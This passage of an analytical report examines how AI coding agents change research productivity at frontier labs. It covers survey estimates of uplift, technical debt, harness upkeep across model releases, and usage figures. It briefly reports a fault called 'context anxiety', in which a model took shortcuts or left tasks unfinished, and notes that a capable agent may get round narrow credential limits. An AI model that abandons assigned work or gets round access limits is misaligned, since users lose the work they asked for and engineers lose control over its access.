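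Such work can still be worth doing. Suppose a dashboard would take ten hours to build by hand but is worth only one hour of ordinary work, so nobody would build it without AI. If an agent lets someone build it in half an hour, they gain the equivalent of half an hour, though they could truthfully report that AI made them 20 times as fast. If checking and fixing the dashboard takes another hour, they lose the equivalent of half an hour, but the code they merged still adds to their output.

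In Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so this additional work was roughly 16% of everything they did.

Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, but they were clearly more useful than a dashboard nobody uses.

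In METR's 2026 survey, the median speed uplift was 3x, while the value uplift was 1.4x to 2x. The gap suggests that such extra work is common, and METR had predicted a gap for this reason. Respondents estimated that their value uplift was 1.3x in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

These numbers are weak evidence about a frontier lab. Only 71 of the 349 respondents were researchers in the survey's classification, while 129 were academics or PhD students. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI tools may have been more willing to take part. Answers to two of the value questions should have matched but didn't, which suggests that respondents found value hard to quantify.

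METR examined seven people who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. Two of them had public results METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's effect in the earlier trial.

In the March 2026 poll that produced the 4x figure, Anthropic tried to exclude extra tasks by asking about output on the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. That is a better question than a general one about productivity, but Anthropic accepts that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such details. METR instead recommends asking about the value of employees' work, and asking their managers, who are more likely to know whether anyone used it.

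### How work changed at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex grew over the same period. However, OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so people might have run more experiments even with the old tools.

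Dividing the number of experiments by the available compute would help, but researchers could raise that ratio by running smaller experiments. The average also includes only people who run experiments. If agents enable others to run their first few, the average could fall even as the lab runs more experiments overall.

OpenAI also tracked what its researchers use agents for. It sorted the agents' tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, into six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined:

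- deciding what to work on
- designing ideas and specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training and evaluations
- analysing results
- communicating findings and decisions

In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of what the agents wrote. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. So agents were taking on some of the work that limits the benefit of faster coding, but little of the work of deciding what to do.

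Counting tokens exaggerates this contrast, because a program can run to thousands of lines while a good reason to drop a project may fit in one sentence. Still, OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The growth in technical help fits the decline in questions to OpenAI's support channel and in attendance at office hours. An Anthropic employee said work there had run on small favours between colleagues, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". People who ask each other for less help may also hear less about each other's work, which could make coordination harder later.

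OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort. One of the inputs its November report measures is how researchers divide their time. This is useful because, in Kwa's model, it indicates how well code substitutes for other work (σ). If coding still takes about half of researchers' time after a large speed-up, σ is close to 1. If it takes much less, the other work is limiting their progress.

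### More ideas than a lab can test

Scientists in other fields also find that the remaining work holds them back. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September, combined a survey of scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of specialised scientific models. Respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours equals working about 1.2 times as fast.

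In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 41% of 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI had produced.

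The survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs, and its respondents may not be typical. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, notes that they were all in the United States or the United Kingdom. They came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), which examined scientific papers, is consistent with the survey. It found only a subtle acceleration, even though more than 40% of the computer science papers it sampled mentioned language models or something similar. However, research that mentions a model may not have used one, and papers take time to appear.

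AI labs have an advantage over most of these scientists because their experiments run on computers, and an agent can launch a training run but can't easily carry out an animal study. Even so, labs are short of chips and people's attention. Anthropic reports an "explosion" of new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it has the capacity to pursue.

A longer list of ideas is useful if researchers can tell which ones are promising. Suppose a team used to have ten ideas a month and test all of them. With AI it has 20 but can test only 12, so its backlog grows by eight a month. If the team chooses at random, it gets 20% more value from its experiments than before. If the ideas' values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum and the team always picks the best 12 of each month's 20, it gets about 65% more. No team can choose that well, but the gap shows how valuable good judgement becomes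 when a team has more ideas than it can test.

Models may eventually help with that choice too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025.

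Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments in which the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so they would still have to judge each suggestion themselves. That would take up some of the time saved on coding, but it is probably a better use of that time than writing code for more experiments than the lab has the capacity to run.

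## Technical debt from AI-written code

Agents give researchers more experiments to choose between and more code to maintain. Technical debt is the future work created by code that was quick to write but is hard to understand, change or trust. Taking on some debt can be sensible because the team gets its result sooner, though it has more work later whenever someone has to work around a shortcut.

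Much research code is discarded before anyone has to fix or extend it. A script that plots one experiment may be useless within a week, so it hardly matters if it is clumsy. Quality matters more in shared training and evaluation code, because many people rely on it for months or years and a bug can spoil their results without crashing anything.

Suppose an agent changes a lab's evaluation code so that it cuts off every answer after 4,000 tokens. Most scores look normal, but methods that make a model reason for longer now seem to hurt its performance, so researchers abandon some that work. If 40 experiments a month use the code and nobody notices for three months, 120 results are in doubt, rather than the one that the same mistake would have affected in a one-off script.

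D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the problem long before coding agents, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software plus some of their own, which are hard to see because they come from how the parts interact. A model mixes its inputs, so altering one can change how it uses all the others. They also suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest being "glue code" that connects it to everything else.

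Sculley and colleagues also describe a practice close to how labs work. Teams often test an idea by adding a branch to working code, then leave the branch there when the experiment ends. Each leftover branch makes the code harder to test. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Agents make branches and glue code much quicker to write, so a lab can now build up this debt faster.

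### Projects that adopted Cursor

The most careful measurement of the trade-off between speed and quality comes from open-source software. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that did not. They matched projects on programming language and past activity, and dated adoption from each project's first Cursor configuration file. They then compared how the two groups changed, which removes trends that affected both. They measured quality with a program that inspects code without running it, counts likely faults and scores how hard the code is to follow.

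| Monthly measure | Average change after adopting Cursor | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings about likely faults | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines and made 55% more commits. In the second month they made about 15% more commits. After that there was no significant gain, but warnings and complexity stayed high.

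It is tempting to conclude that debt used up the speed-up, and He and colleagues did find that projects slowed down after their code became more complex. According to the coefficients in their model, doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines it adds the next month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings reduces them by about 33%. (Their text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, apparently because they calculated the effect as an increase instead of a decrease.)

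But complexity rose by 42% rather than doubling, which would cut added lines by about 22%. In the same model, using Cursor multiplied added lines by 2.8. Complexity would have had to rise more than fourfold to cancel that gain, so debt probably explains only a small part of why the gain faded. He and colleagues think many developers got frustrated with Cursor and used it less or gave it up. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, projects kept adding code faster, and their warnings and complexity also rose more.

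Most of the additional warnings came from having more code rather than worse code. After adjusting for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still made code about 9% more complex. A lab whose staff merge eight times as much code should therefore expect more faults even if each line is as good as before.

AI may also use more lines for the same job. Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's early-2025 trial is 1.83 times as many, though some of the extra lines may have been useful tests. If a codebase ended up 1.83 times as large for the same functions, He and colleagues' model would predict about 67% more warnings.

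Technical debt from AI-written code could be a smaller or larger problem at a frontier lab than in these projects. At least half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so there was often nobody to review the code, and they used much weaker models than those of late 2026. However, hundreds of people may depend on a lab's training code, so a bad change could affect many more people than it would in a small project.

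### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests catch some bad code, but code that passes them may still not be good enough to keep. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

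The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or had bugs that the tests missed. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards, and merging those would have added to the project's technical debt.

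The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so later models may do considerably better. Each agent also had only one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The result is more relevant to a lab that merges whatever passes its tests than to one that has agents revise their work after a review.

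AI-written code can pass a project's tests and still need work before it can be merged. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

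METR estimated that those four changes would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had needed per task. This is only a rough guide, because it relies on subjective estimates for four changes. A team that merges such code without fixing it gets a bigger speed-up that day, but someone may have to fix it later, when they no longer remember what the code was for.

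Companies do some of this repair before merging code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of coding, task tracking and meetings at 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms produced code faster, but their software output did not rise by as much. Measured output can therefore understate how fast agents write code but still accurately reflect how much usable software they add.

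Other problems make it into the codebase. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced 302,600 commits by AI coding assistants in more than 6,000 open-source projects. They ran code checkers on the files before and after each commit, attributed new problems on changed lines to the AI, and checked whether those problems remained in the latest version of the project.

Between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, depending on the assistant. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. About 23% of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked remained in the latest version of the code.

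That figure is hard to interpret because some problems disappeared when someone deleted the code rather than repairing it, and recent problems had had little time to disappear. The study also followed only AI-written commits, so it doesn't show whether people leave fewer problems behind. In one of its examples, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script for Intel's camera software with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script failed when it reached that line, yet the maintainers took three weeks to commit a fix. That delay is worrying for research because the evaluation code that cuts off long answers would give no error at all.

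### When maintenance uses up a speed-up

Whether technical debt eventually cancels the time that agents save depends on how long the code stays in use and who maintains it. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a month on shared code. Writing a small feature by hand takes an hour, and each feature in use needs 1.2 minutes of maintenance a month. Without AI, the team writes 100 features in the first month. In the second, it spends two hours maintaining them and writes 98 more.

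Now suppose agents make writing twice as fast but people still do the maintenance by hand. The team writes 200 features in the first month, which need four hours of maintenance in the second. That leaves 96 hours, enough for 192 features, so the speed-up falls from 2x to 1.96x. If AI-written features need twice as much maintenance as hand-written ones, the team writes 184 features in the second month and the speed-up is 1.88x.

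The table applies the same arithmetic over two years. Each figure is the number of new features per month compared with a team without AI.

| Maintenance of AI-written code | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount per feature, done by hand | 1.77x | 1.56x | 1.22x |
| Twice as much per feature, done by hand | 1.37x | 0.94x | 0.44x |
| Twice as much, by hand, but both teams delete three quarters of their features within the month | 1.83x | 1.67x | 1.39x |
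| Twice as much, but agents make maintenance twice as fast | 1.77x | 1.56x | 1.22x |
| Same amount, and agents make maintenance twice as fast | 2x | 2x | 2x |

In the second row, the team with AI becomes slower than the team without it after about 11 months. But it has written many more features by then, and its total stays ahead for about 30 months. Taking on the debt is still worthwhile if the lab replaces the code before that, for instance because a new kind of model needs different training software. The third row is closer to ordinary research, where people soon delete most of the code they write.

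The last row depends on agents speeding up maintenance as much as they speed up writing code. If they do, the speed-up lasts indefinitely, provided AI-written code is no harder to maintain than the code it replaces.

The example leaves out silent bugs, whose damage has little to do with how long they take to fix. Someone could spend ten minutes fixing the evaluation code that cuts off answers, but would then have to rerun some of the 120 experiments. The reruns need chips, which agents don't make any cheaper.

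### Using agents to repair code

Agents have become very good at some kinds of code repair. Claude made about 800 fixes at Anthropic and, in 2026, rewrote an entire program, a job that teams usually put off for years because it takes so long.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. Jarred Sumner supervised Claude by himself and finished in 11 days, a rate of nearly 49,000 lines a day.

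If a lab can replace half a million lines in two weeks, it can let code get fairly messy before replacing it. Human readability may also matter less. He et al. acknowledge that complexity scores were designed for human-written code and may be too strict for code that machines can check. An agent that can hold a long file in its context may be able to work with tangled code that would slow down a person, but researchers still have to understand their training code well enough to know what an experiment tested.

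Nobody can carefully read 49,000 lines a day, so a rewrite at that speed relies on automatic checks. Bun had a large test suite, and the old version still worked, so Sumner could treat any difference in behavior between the two versions as a probable mistake. A lab can do the same when it rewrites a job launcher or a data loader, because the old one shows what the new one should do. It can also rerun a short training job with the same random seed and check that the results match.

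New research code has no earlier version to check its results against. If a researcher tries a new training method and the model gets slightly worse, the method may be bad or the code may be wrong. Random variation between runs makes it harder to tell which. Suppose a bug lowers a model's score by half a point, and scores of otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 63 runs with the bug and 63 without it, which is infeasible for large training runs.

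A rewrite that matches an old program can also preserve its mistakes. If the old evaluation code cuts off long answers, an exact rewrite will cut them off too, and every test based on the old scores will pass.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes case studies in which agents rebuilt scientific programs. In one, agents rebuilt BamSurgeon, which adds artificial mutations to real DNA data so that scientists can test their methods for finding mutations. The new version ran nearly 60 times as fast as the original in a test on one donor's data. The average error in mutation frequency also fell from 0.076 to 0.034, which could be measured because the intended frequency of each artificial mutation is known in advance. Across the case studies, though, the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

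OpenAI's figures for August to mid-October 2026 suggest a similar limit on its own research code. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, a far higher rate than for writing inference code. Agents may therefore be more useful for noticing problems in shared code than for changing it unsupervised. They would still need some sign of a problem, such as a crash or a sudden jump in a model's error, and code that quietly cuts off answers produces neither.

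Even so, OpenAI's researchers seem to think agents are well worth the trouble they cause. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers could only consider the bugs they had found.

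## Workflow investments that lose value when models change

Even well-written tools need upkeep if they were built for an older model. Engineers write prompts, build harnesses and set up checks to make up for what the current model does badly, and researchers form habits around the same faults. A new model has different faults. With new Opus models coming out every six to nine weeks in mid-2026, some of this work could be out of date before it had saved as much time as it took.

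Suppose the researcher testing a data filter finds that the agent loses track of the job halfway through. They write instructions that split the job into five steps. They also prepare a sample of text with known duplicates. A better model may not need the five steps, but the researcher can still use the sample to check whether its filter works.

### A fault that lasted eight weeks

Cognition had to redesign its coding agent, Devin, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a fault the company calls "context anxiety". When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even though it often had plenty of room left. Cognition added reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt. It also found that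 the problem went away when it enabled a million-token window but used only 200,000 tokens.

Anthropic's engineers handled the fault differently. Their harness for long coding jobs periodically cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with written notes from the last one. The resets worked but slowed runs and used more tokens. The fault was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the leftover resets "dead weight".

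In March 2026, Anthropic described a similar harness in which one agent planned an application, a second built it one feature at a time in "sprints", and a third tested each sprint. With Opus 4.5, a run cost over 20 times as much as using a single agent, but it produced a working video game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. A drastic first cut made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. After Opus 4.6 arrived, the building agent could work for over two hours without sprints, so the engineer dropped them. The engineer kept the planner because, without it, the agent built applications with fewer features. The tester still caught missing features in difficult projects, but it wasted money on anything the new model could reliably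 build alone.

### How much teams throw away

The amount of work a new model makes obsolete varies a lot. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the standing instructions in Claude Code before and after the move to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic removed 26 of 188 lines, or about 14%, and added seven. Ten months later it deleted over 80% of the prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of those instructions may have been useless for months before anyone tried deleting them, so we can't tell how long they were useful.

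Other developers have rebuilt much more than a prompt. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji, a co-founder of the agent company Manus, said in October 2025 that the company had reworked its agent five times since launching it in March. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a February 2026 podcast transcribed by Versolexis that no part of its code was six months old, and he agreed with a host's suggestion that 80% of it was less than a couple of months old.

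New models weren't the only reason for this rebuilding. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents* attributes the first four rebuilds to finding better ways to supply the model with context, which could have happened with the same model. Claude Code is a fast-growing product that its developers change to suit users as well as models, so a research lab's internal tools may change less.

Cursor's developers give the best indication of how much work it takes to adapt a harness. In *Continually improving our agent harness* (2026), Heule and Katz report spending weeks on each new model they get to try before launch. They start with the harness for the most similar model, run tests, have colleagues use it, and adjust the instructions and tools. They have since removed most of the guardrails they built in late 2024, such as a limit on how many tools the agent could call in one turn.

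Moving between companies' models takes extra work. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. A model can use the other format, but it makes more mistakes and uses more reasoning tokens. A frontier lab that mostly uses its own models can avoid much of this work, but its customers may not be able to. Ashley (2026), in *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, counts two migrations for them in a single summer.

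### What keeps its value

The investments most likely to last describe the task or the organisation. Those that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to lose their value.

| Investment | After a better model arrives |
|---|---|
| Workarounds for a fault, such as context resets | Useless once the fault is gone, but still costly to run |
| Splitting tasks by hand | Unnecessary for jobs the new model can do in one go |
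| Detailed rules and examples in prompts | Often redundant, and sometimes a hindrance |
| Tests, and evaluation data with known answers | Still useful until models pass all of them |
| Notes on past decisions and oddities in the code | Still needed, because the code doesn't explain them |
| Sandboxes, access controls and logs | Still needed, often with tighter limits |

The same file can contain both instructions that lose value when models change and instructions that keep it. Claude Code's old prompt limited comments to one line because earlier models wrote bad ones. The new prompt calls for comments that match the surrounding code. Anthropic now recommends keeping a project's instruction file short and using most of it for things the agent couldn't easily work out, such as an unusual rule about where certain definitions belong.

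Security measures last longer if they don't depend on the model being weak. Engineers who give an agent a credential with narrow permissions are assuming the agent can't do much harm with them, and a more capable model may find a way. Anthropic instead keeps credentials outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. It also keeps the sandbox, the harness and the log of each session separate, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others.

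Some investments become more valuable when models change. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports how agents that summarised their earlier work to free up space scored on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much summarising the engineers allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. The newer models were probably also better at searching, but the setup clearly didn't need replacing.

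Ji described a way to predict which designs will last. Manus keeps its agent's architecture fixed and switches between weaker and stronger models. If a stronger model does much better in the same architecture, the design will probably suit future models too. A lab could similarly test a workaround by running both models without it. If removing it hurts the weaker model but makes no difference to the stronger one, the workaround probably won't be useful for much longer.

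### When to invest and when to wait

An investment is worth making if:

gain per month × months of useful life > cost

Suppose an engineer spends 80 hours on a workaround that saves colleagues 40 hours a month. It has to last two months to save as much time as it took to build. If a new model makes it unnecessary after six weeks, it will have saved only about 55 hours. A set of tests that takes 400 hours to write and saves 30 hours a month is a better investment if it lasts two years, because it saves 720 hours.

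The team of 100 from the earlier example spent 45 person-months on new workflows and then gained 30 a month. Now suppose the team has to redo half the investment every three months. That takes 22.5 person-months each time, or 7.5 a month, and reduces the net gain from 30 to 22.5. More generally, if the team redoes a share s of an investment of cost C every T months, and its gross gain is g a month:

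net gain per month = g − sC/T

The table shows the team's net gain in person-months a month.

| Share redone for each new model | New model every 3 months | Every 2 months | Every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5 | 27.8 | 27 |
| 25% | 26.3 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 18.8 | 15 |
| 100% | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |

These figures assume the team keeps its full gain while it updates the workflows. If the gain halved for a month after each quarterly release, the team would lose another five person-months a month on average, and the 22.5 would fall to 17.5.

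Assuming that half the investment must be redone for every model is probably too pessimistic for a frontier lab, because a few engineers can adapt a shared harness for everyone. If four of them spend three weeks on it, that takes about 2.8 person-months, which the team gains back in about three days. Retraining people takes more time. If all 100 researchers spend two working days finding out what a new model can do, that adds about 9.5 person-months. The total is just over a quarter of the original investment. With a new model every two months, the net gain is about 24 person-months per month.

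Waiting for the next model can be better if it is coming soon. Suppose the team could use its new workflows for m months before the release. Building them now gains the team 30m person-months in that time, but the team then has to spend 22.5 person-months redoing half the work. If it waits, it builds everything only once. Waiting is therefore better if 30m is less than 22.5, which means less than about 23 days of use. This limit rises to a month and a half if the new model would make all the work obsolete, and falls to less than five days if it would make only a tenth obsolete.

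This choice depends only on the part of the investment that the team would have to redo. A team that expects a new model next month can still write tests and documentation now, and wait to build workarounds until it has tried the model.

The team in the example also takes three months to build its workflows, and in 2026 a new model would probably have arrived before the team finished. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, for example, were released ten weeks apart, according to dates given by Willison. Building one workflow at a time would be safer, because each could start saving time before the next release.

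### Why skilled users may delay

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) models an economy in which each generation, or "vintage", of technology requires its own skills. People learn one vintage when young and use that experience later. New vintages arrive at a steady rate that nobody in the model can influence.

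Under fairly general conditions, a technology's use peaks some time after it appears, when a better one may already exist. If new technologies arrive faster, skilled people shift towards newer ones and each technology spreads faster. This suggests that frequent model releases could shorten adoption lags, because people have less reason to become experts in something that will soon be obsolete.

*Experience vs. obsolescence* extends the model to people who keep building skills. Skill earns the most when a technology is young and few people have mastered it, and earns nothing extra by the time the technology disappears. This gives people who use AI agents a reason to learn a new model's particular strengths soon after its release or not at all.

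Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, show why experts may hold back from adopting better technologies. Their model has a single user who gets better at a technology by using it. Each technology has a maximum productivity, so the user can keep improving in the long run only by switching to better ones. But the user temporarily loses some expertise with each switch, and loses more when the new technology is a bigger leap. Someone who is very good with an old technology may therefore never switch, while a less skilled person, who has less expertise to lose, may keep switching and eventually overtake them.

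Suppose an expert produces 100 units of work a month in the usual way. A new way of working would yield 80 a month for the first three months and 130 after that. Over a year, the expert would lose 60 units and then gain 270, so switching is worthwhile. If the new way became obsolete after four months, the expert would lose 60 and gain only 30. A colleague who produces 60 units a month in the usual way would gain from the first month even if the new way yielded only 70.

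Fast turnover can therefore encourage or discourage switching, depending mainly on how much of people's skill carries over. Both economic models treat the loss of skill as central, but a researcher who can write a clear specification for one agent can probably write one for the next. A lab can also move all its staff to a new model in a day, whereas the skilled workers in Chari and Hopenhayn's economy are spread across several technologies.

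Replacing a model is easier than changing the habits people formed with the old one. Cherny described tracking down a memory leak by hand, with the usual diagnostic tools, while another engineer on the team asked Claude Code to find it. Claude Code found it first. Cherny had created the product but still underestimated it, remarking that "my brain is still stuck somewhere six months ago at times". This is only one anecdote, but it fits Hua's finding that developers who upgraded did not seem to give the new model harder work.

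### Models that need less help

There is a good argument that frequent releases will shorten adoption lags. Cherny estimated that scaffolding might improve performance by 10 to 20%, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. If so, a team that does nothing for a few months may perform nearly as well as one that spent those months on workarounds. Cherny recommends deleting an overgrown instruction file, starting again, and adding back only the instructions that prove necessary, which should be fewer each time.

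Agents can also do more of the migration themselves. Anthropic has added a command to Claude Code that helps users trim their instruction files. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had Codex write its tests, documentation and internal tools as well as its product, so it could presumably have Codex revise them too. If agents halve the work of rebuilding, the team of 100 spends 3.75 person-months a month on upkeep instead of 7.5, and its net gain rises to about 26. If agents halve only the work done after the next release, the team should wait for that release if it could use the workflows for less than about 34 days beforehand, up from 23 days.

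An old harness can also prevent a new model from using its full ability. Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when Anthropic let the model write code to filter its search results instead of feeding it every result. The ability goes unused until engineers make such a change, and they can sometimes end this adoption lag by deleting part of the harness.

But models don't yet make all of this work unnecessary. Sonnet 4.5 took notes without being asked, so Cognition tried relying on them instead of its own memory system. The notes left out important details, and performance got worse. Anthropic's first attempt to strip down its application harness also failed. Its engineer concluded that better models change which harnesses are useful but don't reduce their number, because people start attempting harder tasks. Heule and Katz expect harnesses to become more important as developers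 coordinate several specialised agents. Cursor sells a harness and Anthropic sells models, so each has a commercial reason to emphasise its own product. But both have found that some of the software around the model is still worth building.

Users also have to establish whether they can trust a new model. Without a record of past tasks, the researcher who needed about 59 clean checks to trust an agent might have to repeat much of that work for each model. If they had saved the 59 tasks with correct results and an automatic way to check new output against those results, the new model could redo the tasks overnight, and the researcher would only have to look at the failures. They would occasionally need to replace the saved tasks as they moved on to harder work.

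Much of the technical work can happen before a model's release. On the day Sonnet 4.5 came out, Cognition published its account of rebuilding Devin. Cursor adapts its harness during early access. A frontier lab can start even earlier because it trains the model. But its researchers can't change their habits until they have used the model, so giving more of them early access could shorten the lag more than further work on the harness would.

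## Uptake in frontier labs and in ordinary firms

A frontier lab can get past an adoption lag sooner than its customers, partly because it has early access to new models. By August 2026, researchers at OpenAI were using agents far more than most people elsewhere. But some of them used agents more than ten times as much as others, and a lab with such uneven use may gain less than its average use suggests.

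### Why a lab can start sooner

Suppose a bank and a frontier lab both want to use a new model. The bank may need three months to agree a contract, check how its data will be handled and find the money. The lab's staff may start using the model a month before its release, which puts them four months ahead. Most of that lead disappears after the first purchase, since the bank's contract will probably cover later models too, but the lab's staff still get each new model a month early. If a new model comes out every two months, the bank's staff are one model behind half the time.

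The Rundown AI argues that this advantage could compound if researchers use an unreleased model to improve the next one. Outsiders also need time after a release to learn what the lab's staff have already worked out.

The lab's staff can also use the model far more. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex carried out largely at OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) call the company an "unusually favorable environment" for agents. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use them. Staff know the models well, attend training sessions and swap tips. A researcher who finds a fault in Codex can take it to the people who build it.

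Frontier labs can also adopt AI more easily because much of their work is software, which is already digital and splits into separate pieces that a programmer can often test. They have a stronger motive to adopt it than most firms, because using their own product shows them how to improve it. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Secrecy can slow labs down by keeping staff from using another company's tools properly. In January 2026, the Google engineer Jaana Dogan tried Claude Code on the problem of coordinating many agents, which teams at Google had been working on since the previous year. According to Dogan's post, quoted in Willison (2026), Claude Code took an hour to generate what the teams had built. But Dogan was testing it on a toy version and could give it only three paragraphs with no proprietary details. A frontier lab can hardly show its training code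 to a competitor's model, so its staff may spend months with the second-best tool, while a bank can switch to whichever agent is best.

Labs also have large private codebases that a model is unlikely to know as well as popular public software, and agents can suddenly lose access under new security rules, as happened at OpenAI in July. Agents need chips as well. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference compute and $3 billion on training compute, so inference and training were already competing for large amounts of compute before staff relied on agents. A lab with no spare chips has to run fewer experiments to make room for agents, whereas an ordinary firm just pays for them.

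### Usage at OpenAI and Anthropic

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculated the figures using the prices it charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

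Most of the increase was recent. The figure in OpenAI's chart, as Willison describes it, was near zero in February and about $150 in June, then rose steeply from late July. This steep rise began more than a month before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so early access to a better model may have contributed. The dollar figure would also rise if people switched to a model that cost more per token but gave it the same amount of work.

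OpenAI also measured how long agents ran in its research organisation. Until June, they ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour, equivalent to every researcher running about three agents all day.

An hour of an agent's time is not the same as an hour of a person's, though. The agent may write code much faster, or it may spend the hour on a hopeless approach. In the June study, Johnston and colleagues counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time. If OpenAI used the same rule in August, an agent waiting for a slow test to finish would have counted as working.

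The figures for Anthropic are a year older and come from a survey of its staff. Respondents reported that over the year to August 2025, the share of their daily work in which they used Claude rose from 28% to 59%, and their productivity gain rose from 20% to 50%.

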